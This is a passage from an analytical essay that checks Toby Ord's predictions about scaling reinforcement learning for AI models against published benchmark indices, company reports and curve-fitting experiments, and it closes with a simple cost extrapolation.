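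Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks and doesn't have this upper limit. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the model a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. The increase of about 16 points a year is close to the trend since 2024. Neither measure shows a slowdown in the year after Ord's essay.

However, neither shows how much of the progress came from rewards. SemiAnalysis, a technology analysis firm, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, training after pretraining produced 18 months of gains. But several things have improved since then, including pretraining. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company's new pretraining method matches the ability its previous method achieved, with less than a tenth of the computation.

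Published curves for reward training are more direct evidence. Meta reports that success on the training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, for single attempts and for the best of 16. Accuracy also rose on tasks outside the training set. These charts are Meta's own, and they plot results against training steps, not operations or dollars.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether such curves predict later results. They fitted the curves to the first 200 updates and then continued training to 350, nearly doubling the computation. The results of a model trained on mathematics alone stayed close to the straight line. When they added programming problems to the training, the results began to level off, and the S-shaped curve predicted them better. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning. A roughly twofold extrapolation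 is weak evidence about the increases of a thousandfold or more that Ord discusses.

Few developers disclose how much they spend on each stage, but Cursor, which makes a programming tool, is an exception. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company used 20 times as much reinforcement learning as for the previous version, on the same pretrained model, and that post-training took more computing than pretraining the base model. A developer can therefore find it worthwhile to go beyond the point where Ord expected cheap scaling to end, at least for a specialised product.

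Epoch AI also estimates that final training runs account for only a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest goes to experiments and other work. If so, a tenfold increase in reward training for one model would raise a company's total spending by much less than Ord's factor of 5.5, unless spending on experiments grew at the same rate.

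### Which of Ord's predictions can be scored

Some of Ord's claims concern quantities that developers keep private, while public results bear on others.

| Claim | What would test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Matching 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reward training | Curves for frontier models with numbered axes for both | No published test; steeper curves exist at small scale |
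| Reward training stops being cheap after about another tenfold increase | Its share of training costs | Cursor's share passed one half; the largest developers have not published theirs |
| Further gains come mainly from more reasoning tokens | Scores at a fixed number of tokens | The FrontierMath example points the other way |
| Gains become narrower | Progress in areas without reward training | Mixed |

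In the FrontierMath example, a newer model reached the same score with about a ninth of the tokens, so longer reasoning alone can't explain the improvement. The example doesn't show whether the improvement came from pretraining, rewards or imitation of another model. Ord also allowed for one more jump after GPT-5, and some of the progress in 2026 may be that jump. The lack of a slowdown is therefore evidence against a pessimistic reading of his essay, but it doesn't settle whether his claim about reward training is correct.

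Ord's prediction about narrowness is the easiest to study in public. He expected scaling up reinforcement learning to produce fewer surprising abilities than scaling up pretraining did, because text covers every subject and rewards cover only the tasks that somebody built. He recalls that DeepMind's early agents mastered single games but gained little that helped with others. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics reliably improved performance in mathematics, but its effect on other tasks varied. When a Qwen model and a Gemma model trained on the same problems, one often improved on other tasks where the other got worse.

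This partly supports Ord, but rewards may not be the cause of the narrow gains. Cheng and colleagues also trained both models to imitate worked mathematics solutions, which generally harmed performance in other areas more than training with rewards did. So training on a narrow set of tasks can produce narrow gains under either method. Their experiment can't show how either method compares with pretraining on all subjects.

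### Why progress doesn't test the theorems

The exponential lower bounds apply to learners with no useful starting point and no feedback along the way. Developers deliberately avoid these conditions when they ask for tasks with a pass rate of at least 2%. Successful training has therefore mostly been on tasks to which the bounds never applied.

The favourable theorems don't predict the record either. They give the number of episodes needed at a known level of coverage, but nobody can calculate how much coverage another trillion tokens of text will provide for a month-long project. They also don't predict how many tasks companies will build or how much they will spend.

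The cost of reward training can rise steeply even while agents' abilities improve at a steady rate. Suppose each doubling of the length of tasks that agents can complete requires twice as many episodes, each twice as long, so that the number of tokens quadruples. With three doublings a year, task length grows 8-fold each year and the number of tokens grows 64-fold. A developer that starts by spending 1% of its pretraining cost on reward training would be spending 64% after one year and 41 times the pretraining cost after two.
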